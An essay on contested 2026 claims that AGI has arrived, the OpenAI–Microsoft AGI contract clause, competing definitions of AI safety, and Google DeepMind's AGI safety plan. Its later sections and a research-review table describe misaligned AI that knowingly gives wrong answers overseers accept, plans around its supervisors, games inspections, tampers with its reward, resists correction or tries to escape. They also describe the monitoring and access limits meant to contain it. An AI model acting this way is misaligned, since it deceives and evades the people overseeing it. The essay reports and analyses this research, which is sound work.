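Some promises take effect only when AGI arrives or comes close, such as OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is about to build it. Such a promise is useful only if the people who made it can tell when that has happened, or can agree on someone to tell them. Two episodes in 2026 tested whether they can. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote a contract in which large sums had depended on the arrival of AGI. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived.

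### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra works inside ordinary software instead of only advising the user, and OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return from a wage statement. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He thought the milestone "might be about this model" but left users to decide.

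Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way.

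On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. TechSpot noted that he had also made an AGI claim in March, when he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Gary Marcus replied to the September post within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

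Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the organisation behind the main AGI conference, finds that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang gave no definition but that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase comes with no test. However, Huang and Nvidia have described AGI as a system that passes professional and standardised exams in many fields with top-tier scores, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This is an easier standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system can pass a law exam without being able to handle a client's case from start to finish.

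Both men had money at stake. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more would follow. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from someone else, though they don't make the claim false, as The Next Web also says. Investors did not treat the announcement as historic. Three days after the post, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why the market didn't care.

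### What the tests showed

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed. Some of those tests are old and informal. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and to pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, it must do the jobs that people do for pay. A system passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

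On newer benchmarks the scores were high but uneven:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
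| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4% |

The Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. If the proof holds, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but most of the credit belongs to the internal model rather than to Astra, the model Huang was praising.

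The strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of François Chollet's benchmark. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from what Astra could retain between turns. In the standard setup, it kept only the notes it wrote. In the other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and at least 96.7% with the adapter.

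There is a good case for either number. A person playing a game does not forget her train of thought after every move, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people took the test. Brockman would presumably prefer the adapter, since he told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through written notes or another way is a detail. However, the standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. So if an agreement had set the test for AGI as 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the setup, the parties would still have argued about whether Astra passed.

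ARC Prize also measured how many actions Astra needed, because a player who learns quickly wastes few moves. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median excludes people who gave up on the level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

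Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

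Marcus pointed to a different test, a set of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus had helped to write another definition, the 100-point scheme based on human psychology, before turning to the ten tasks. The complaint has some force, because a claim that AGI has arrived is harder to settle when critics switch standards after a result comes in or when executives name no standard.

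### General intelligence as the best explanation

Some researchers considered the question settled well before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that general intelligence is the best explanation of what large language models can do. People cannot look inside one another's heads, so they infer intelligence from how someone talks and solves problems across many subjects. Chen and colleagues apply the same inference to machines. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either.

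The strength of this kind of inference depends on how poorly other explanations fit the evidence. The main alternative is that a model has learned an enormous number of separate skills from its training data and has no general ability. The two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar tasks, where separate skills should help little. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore strengthen the argument, although developers can practise on the benchmark's public games.

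The argument gives stronger support for the claim that a system has some general intelligence than for the claim that it has enough to count as AGI, and how much is enough depends on the definition. A ten-year-old child, for example, is generally intelligent but would not meet a definition that requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how this happens with a cruder argument, that today's systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The argument can succeed if AGI means outperforming that adult on a broad enough set of tasks. But if AGI means matching the same adult across the whole range of human mental abilities, a system that cannot store new memories fails, however well it does on other tasks. Both definitions mention a well-educated adult, so a speaker can switch between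 them without anyone noticing.

The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is already out of date. It cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that AGI had not arrived. Astra has since come close to a perfect score on that benchmark's successor, at least with the provider adapter. The paper's logical point still holds, because better scores do not determine which of the two definitions to use.

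### The Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more practical reason to settle the matter, because when Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter.

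OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI, and from then on Microsoft's licence would not cover new AGI systems, VentureBeat explained. In principle, the clause kept the most powerful technology in the hands of a nonprofit with a public mission. It also let OpenAI deny Microsoft, its commercial partner, rights to those systems by declaring that it had attained AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so prematurely.

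A later agreement, in 2023, added the $100 billion profit condition, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this condition to documents that The Information described in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition therefore seemed to put AGI many years away.

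The profit condition is somewhat more precise than the original wording, but it still leaves room for dispute. The systems had only to be *able* to generate the profits, and two companies with opposite interests could disagree for years about whether they were.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement also reduced the consequences of that decision (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would consider.

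The panel arrangement lasted six months in that form. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and are now "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also read the phrase about technology progress as an apparent reference to that clause.

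The companies did not explain why they made the change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the public record does not show that they found the trigger unworkable, or whether the panel still has any role. Perhaps Microsoft simply wanted predictable income and OpenAI wanted other cloud providers. But each revision reduced the role of OpenAI's own judgement, and the last one replaced the word "AGI" with calendar dates.

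If the October terms had still applied in September, Brockman's opinion of Astra could have been the first step towards ending OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The panel would have had to choose between 62.7% and 99.9%, or find another basis for its decision. Under the April terms, he could welcome reporters to the AGI era without any apparent effect on what either company owed the other.

### A contested word or a vague one?

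*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI never had a settled meaning for the tests or the contract to capture. It compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. Calling something art partly describes it and partly praises it, so people who agree on every fact about a painting can still disagree about whether it is art. The paper finds a similar mixture in "intelligence", since some people value finished work, others the ability to learn quickly, and others breadth. It predicts that stronger AI will not end the dispute by itself.

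This position is milder than saying the term is meaningless, because each rival definition has content, and a system can either meet it or not. But there is no shared reason to prefer one definition, and the choice often favours somebody. The paper therefore asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rule. Under OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft, the answer to most of these questions was OpenAI.

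Governments face the same problem with less bargaining power. Microsoft could renegotiate, but a country that copies a laboratory's definition into its law has no say when the laboratory revises it. The paper gives the example of 19 Latin American countries that produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of its investment in AI. It argues that a state should be able to challenge an imported definition and refuse later changes, though it need not write every benchmark itself. The paper also acknowledges that shared definitions make it easier for countries to compare and trade.

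The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving takes a more forgiving view of the word. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as a driver's destination. When she is far away, the name is good enough for choosing a road. She needs to ask exactly where the Bay Area begins only when she is almost there, and the lack of a sharp border does not mean that she has been driving towards nothing.

Much of the history fits this comparison. Nobody thinks Deep Blue was AGI, and hardly anyone would refuse to call a machine AGI if it did every mental task better than every human. For decades people could use the word for a distant prospect, and the disputes grew serious as the systems improved. Brockman describes a moment that failed to arrive on schedule, and a driver who had reached the suburbs might describe entering the city in the same way.

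But the range of systems that might count as AGI has turned out to be wide. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI, and three years later ARC Prize would not call a far stronger model AGI. The comparison also assumes that everyone has the same goal. Some people want a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, and others want one that can replace an office. They may welcome the same advances for a long time before they discover that their goals differ. Both diagnoses seem partly right, since the word is vague about how much ability is enough and people also disagree about which abilities matter.

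Vagueness and disagreement about what matters need different remedies. Lawmakers often deal with vagueness by drawing a line somewhere reasonable. People mature gradually, but an age of majority works because the date is easy to check and the same line applies to everyone. If AGI were only vague, a contract could name a test, a setup and a pass mark, and the parties could accept a slightly arbitrary result. Where people disagree about what matters, any such line favours one side, so they also need a fair way to choose it and an independent body to apply it. The October 2025 panel would have provided the independent body but, as far as the announcement shows, not a fair way to choose the line.

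On either diagnosis, the term "AGI" is safer in a statement of purpose than in a trigger. "Prepare for AGI" can guide a research budget for ten years even if nobody knows exactly what counts as AGI. But a rule like "stop when AGI arrives" requires someone to judge unclear cases, and that person often has the most to lose from stopping. Axios reports that OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety tests before its release. The company did so because the model's hacking skills might reach the "critical" level in its safety rules, so nobody had to decide first whether Astra was AGI.

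## What counts as AI safety work?

OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking skills count as AI safety work on almost any definition. People disagree about whether to include a study of racial bias in lending software or an essay on whether intelligent machines would seek power. The disagreement has practical effects. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get money and which experts governments consult.

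### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways to define the boundary of AI safety. On the first, which they call the Safety Conception, a project counts as AI safety work if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm do not matter, so work on biased lending and on human extinction both count.

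The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. For example, a 2021 overview by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research in machine learning with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

The Engineering Conception is the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers look for ways in which a machine and the people around it could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes. Many people think AI researchers could learn from safety engineers, but under this view a project counts as AI safety only if it uses safety engineering methods.

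| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a mortgage algorithm for racial bias | Yes | No | If it uses engineering methods |
| Arguing about whether intelligent machines would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a driverless car's vision reliable in fog | Yes | Only if it helps to prevent a future catastrophe | Yes |
| Designing AI that gives citizens new forms of political representation | No | No | No |

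Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but still treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Their evidence is a collection of definitions, mission statements and introductory texts. It shows that this narrow usage of "AI safety" is common, but it doesn't establish how common.

One of their examples of the broad usage, the definition by Amodei and colleagues, also fits badly. It covers only accidents, and that boundary matches none of the three conceptions because it depends on how a harm comes about, not on how large it is.

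### The argument for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to improve the concept of AI safety, not just report how people use it. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what makes the field's central projects parts of one field.
2. It should also help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.
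3. The Safety Conception serves the first purpose better than any narrower or wider concept.
4. It also serves the second purpose better.
5. Researchers and policymakers should therefore adopt it.

They support the third premise by noting how varied the field already is. It includes both philosophical arguments about power-seeking and software that flags unusual inputs, all aimed at preventing harm. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophy, and the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the technical work. Most of that work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods usually apply to small harms as well as large ones. A wider concept than theirs would include projects with no shared aim.

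A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception could answer that present models are like laboratory mice. Cancer researchers experiment on mice to help human patients, and a researcher can experiment on today's chatbots to prevent a later catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this needs the extra assumption that lessons from present models will carry over to future ones. They add that if two teams ran much the same experiment, only the team that wrote about future systems would count as doing AI safety, which they call gatekeeping.

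The complaint is fair, but it also applies to their own definition, which depends on aims. Suppose one team tests a program's reliability to protect its users, while another runs the same test only to increase sales. Under the Safety Conception, only the first team is doing AI safety research.

For the fourth premise, they imagine three research communities. In the first, funders rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The second community does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. Both restrictions rule out some useful projects and experts before anyone has compared them with the rest, so the first community should prevent more harm. A narrow definition could also help companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

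This comparison is nearly true by construction, because a community that funds whatever prevents the most harm will prevent the most harm if its estimates are good. But a definition only determines which projects belong to a field, not how well people rank them, and funders in a broadly defined field could still follow fashion.

People in other fields may deal with the harms that a narrow definition of AI safety leaves out, just as hospitals, not fire brigades, treat heart disease. But the definition does damage if money and political influence go only to work labelled AI safety.

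Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social harms and research on catastrophes should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals. They also think that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider proposals that never mention catastrophe.

### What even a broad field leaves out

Some important questions about AI have little to do with preventing harm. Suppose a city lets an AI system allocate public housing, and the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. Residents may still ask who gave it the authority to decide. A person who is refused a flat may deserve an explanation, even if it prevents no future mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy mostly outside AI safety, along with justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. They also leave out work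 on positive uses, such as the political tools in the table. A project can belong to more than one field, so a study of explanations might count as AI safety for some purposes but not others.

These exclusions answer the charge that the Safety Conception covers everything, but they worry people who care about the excluded questions. On 1 November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Many people welcomed her mention of current harms. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI". If officials listen only to concerns about safety, people with complaints about legitimacy will have to describe them as harms to be heard.

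### What researchers have published

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approached the question by reviewing published research. They searched two large academic databases for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or deletion. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by tracing work related to 11 influential papers.

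They next read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or had results that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven, which they sorted by the risk each addressed.

| Type of risk, from most to least common | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels in the training data make a classifier unreliable |
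| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a system reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is supposed to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while it is learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input in order to fool the system |
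| Changing conditions | A system meets situations unlike those in its training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that dealt directly with existential risk fell into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than preventing extinction, and that it continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe.

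The review shows that many researchers work on safety without mentioning extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the proportions. "Robust" is an ordinary statistical term for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it was likely to find many papers on noise and outliers. The search also had no terms for fairness or discrimination, so it could not measure how much work on those subjects might belong to the field.

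Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge other limits. They closed the search on 1 November 2023. They left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, although safety research often appears first in that form. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who worry about existential risk do much of their writing, so the review was bound to undercount their work. Assigning keywords to the papers also required judgement, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think this had little effect on their overall conclusions.

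Their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), added 1,397 papers from safety laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025, and compared the enlarged collection with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers now appeared to focus mainly on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that people could already observe. Whether AI safety looks like ordinary engineering or preparation for dangerous future systems therefore depends partly on which sources a reviewer searches.

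In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh concludes from the first review that a credible policy agenda should keep unlikely catastrophes in view but give priority to the risks that people can already measure. A count of papers can't support that ranking. Researchers may publish a lot about noisy data because it is important, or because it is easy to study.

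### Would a broad field neglect catastrophe?

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by analogy, arguing that nobody expects the US agency that protects workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination and retrain workers who are laid off.

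*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes both men and connects their complaints to the psychologist Nick Haslam's theory that concepts of harm tend to expand over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, but it came to include milder acts (vertical creep) and new settings such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep). Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has expanded in both directions. Safety engineers traditionally tried to keep the risk of harm to health, property and the environment at an acceptable level. AI researchers have added milder harms, such as low mood after heavy use of a chatbot, and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice.

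They also classify existential risk as a new kind of harm, so on their account neither side of the present dispute is simply defending the original meaning of safety. The claim that these harms are new is convincing for injustice but less so for extinction, because killing everybody is a harm to health. The larger change is in the evidence, since nobody can study past losses of control over a superintelligent machine the way an aircraft engineer can study past crashes.

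Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall. A broader definition can help developers notice how different risks interact, and press them to state which harms they have considered. But if every problem with AI counts as a safety problem, the word "safety" becomes useless in practice. Companies can also more easily present a more capable model as a safer one.

People who fear extinction worry that a broad field will spend its money on smaller, more familiar problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority, but that a well-run field would still prioritize it if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm.

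An example with invented numbers shows how much this reply settles. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A is certain to avert 100 units of harm. Project B addresses a threat that may not be real. If it is real, B lowers the chance of losing 1,000,000 units by one percentage point. If p is the probability that the threat is real, B can be expected to avert

p × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000p

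units of harm. B is better than A when 10,000p is more than 100, which means when p is above 1%.

| Probability that the threat is real | Harm A averts | Harm B averts on average | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | A |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | B |

Two people can accept the Safety Conception and agree on every other number, yet choose different projects because one estimates p at 0.1% and the other at 10%. The broad definition turns their dispute into one about the value of p but doesn't resolve it.

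The other numbers matter too. If B lowers the chance of disaster by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it averts at most 100 units and cannot avert more than A, even if the threat is certain. If the funder counts the loss of future generations and raises the stakes to a billion units, the original B averts more than A whenever p is above one in 100,000.

A funder with several grants to give need not spend them all on one kind of work. Suppose p is 10%, and each further project like B achieves half as much as the one before. The first four would avert 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 units on average. The fifth would avert about 63, so A then becomes the better choice. Even someone who is quite worried about catastrophe may therefore have reason to fund some work on present harms.

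Arguing about p is better than arguing about definitions, because people can bring evidence about a probability, while a definition can exclude one side before the discussion starts. But ranking by merit still depends on the judges. A committee can count A's results within a year but may never learn whether B did anything. Members who dislike guesswork may choose A every time, whatever the calculation shows, and members who accept any estimate of the stakes, however large, may always choose B. A separate budget for catastrophes guards against the bias toward A, but not against accepting any estimate of the stakes.

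### Who has set the terms?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives social background to the estimates of p. It studies the community that formed around existential risk from AI from the early 2000s onwards. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, or believed that people today should give great weight to the distant future.

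Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, takes a job building language models because of it, and later realises that the same community is influencing companies, journalists and governments. Money helped the community grow, including large sums in 2022 from the Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

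How people came to a belief can affect how much weight to give their agreement, even though it does not show that the belief is false. In a guide for newcomers to AI safety, the language-model researcher Sam Bowman (2022) reported a consensus in the field that AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to a global catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that figure will put p well above 1% in the example. But a consensus among people who read the same forums and seek the same grants is weaker evidence than the same consensus among people who reached it separately. The same caution applies to AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and shared assumptions.

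Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, were concerned about who would set the field's priorities as governments and companies turned to it for answers. They wrote that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. These examples give some support to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that work labelled AI safety attracts funding, but they don't show that spending on AI safety caused the cuts to trust and safety teams.

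Lazar and Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. The blueprint had similarly treated discrimination and bias as safety matters and called for independent audits of AI companies (Wang, *Contesting AI Safety*, 2024). Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* (2025) invites writers from outside the United States and Europe to examine Western definitions of AI safety.

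This question complicates ranking by merit because somebody has to decide what a unit of harm is. It is fairly easy to compare two diseases by how many people they kill, but much harder to say how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death, or how bad it is to lose a fair election. People with different experience of AI may answer differently, which can change the ranking even if everyone agrees on p.

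### A separate field for AGI

Some people would avoid the dispute over what "AI safety" covers by giving work on AGI its own name. In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote an introduction to what he called "AGI safety". He worried that people might build agents much more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human goals, and that humanity could then become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

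Harding and Kirk-Giannini think Ngo used "AGI safety" as a new name for AI safety and defined the field by its concern with catastrophe. The word "general" could also be read as an attempt to be precise. They say their argument applies in either case, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

Bowman used "AI safety", "AI alignment", "AGI safety" and "AI existential safety" as names for the single project of ensuring that progress in AI does not lead to a civilisation-ending catastrophe. But he warned newcomers that "AI safety" was "extremely vague" and that many projects and funders using the name had little to do with that aim. With a narrower name, a donor who wants to prevent extinction would at least know what she is paying for.

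Different standards of success are another reason for separate names. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, follows Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if deploying it has no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard makes some sense to someone who thinks disaster is otherwise almost certain, but no regulator would approve an aircraft or a medical chatbot on those terms. A shared label could badly mislead people who hear that an AGI is safe.

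Bowman also described a difference in political strategy. AI ethics researchers tended to be openly on the left and hostile to big technology companies, while AI safety researchers usually avoided divisive subjects and tried to build coalitions. He thought this difference followed from their aims. Regulation in the United States or the European Union can greatly reduce many present harms, but it can't prevent a global catastrophe if a laboratory elsewhere continues dangerous work, and it may hold back the most careful laboratories.

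A broad label can also cause political problems. According to *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used that to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The association was easier to make because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. A separate name might have protected some of those concerns from being dismissed this way, but it would not have helped people harmed by biased systems.

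Separate institutions also have drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. In their second study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn about dividing the work so that one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Problems that involve both can go unstudied, and each group may waste time rediscovering what the other already knows.

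AGI safety could be a speciality within a broad field of AI safety, a middle course between a single undivided field and two unrelated ones. Cardiologists, for example, have their own journals, conferences and charities but still belong to medicine. This arrangement is compatible with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's two purposes, as long as the specialists don't claim the name of the whole field or speak for all of it when governments ask for advice. Cardiology is a separate speciality because heart diseases need their own methods. Similarly, the case for a speciality in AGI safety depends on whether AGI would cause problems that work on other AI systems would miss.

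## What would AGI change about safety work?

The case for giving AGI its own kind of safety work rests on four premises:

1. People will no longer be able to check what the system produces.
2. The system will be able to pursue aims over long periods and act strategically, which includes planning around the people who supervise it.
3. Some of its failures will be permanent, so nobody can make it safe by trial and error.
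4. Preparation must therefore begin before the system exists.

If these premises are all true, safety engineers lose two things they usually rely on. They can't assume that a system won't change its behavior to pass an inspection, as an aircraft engineer can when inspecting a wing. They also can't count on having time to find the cause of one failure before it leads to others, as investigators can after a plane crash. Critics can respond that a premise is false, or that it applies equally to systems nobody calls AGI.

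### Google DeepMind's plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) turn these premises into a research plan. The group of 30 is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Shane Legg. Their plan covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction clearly qualifies, but a self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. They leave the cases in between for society to decide.

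"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" considers a system at Level 4 of DeepMind's grid (the 99th percentile of skilled adults), which it renames "Exceptional AGI". The paper uses this level only as an illustration. It says nobody can name one level at which all the dangers appear, because different harms depend on different abilities.

They sort the dangers into four areas.

| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example |
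|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers accept |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | It runs a power grid and overloads a line that needed maintenance |
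| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose control as they rely more on AI |

The areas need different remedies, because misuse calls for defences against a hostile person and misalignment calls for defences against a hostile system. They can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape. Shah and colleagues say that the same four areas apply to AI in general, not only AGI.

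The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, so the paper predicts that testing and other standard engineering will work about as well as they do for human mistakes, which very rarely cause severe harm. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone. The focus therefore reflects what a company's engineers can fix, not how much harm each area might cause. The paper describes governance as at least as important as the technical work. If only one of two companies blocks misuse, a criminal can switch to the other company's model.

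The plan for preventing misuse is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, to restrict access, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model from theft. A "red team" then attacks these safeguards to find their weaknesses. To prevent misalignment, developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goal. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy.

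Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause serious harm. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that good governance seems essential either way.

### Can people still check the work?

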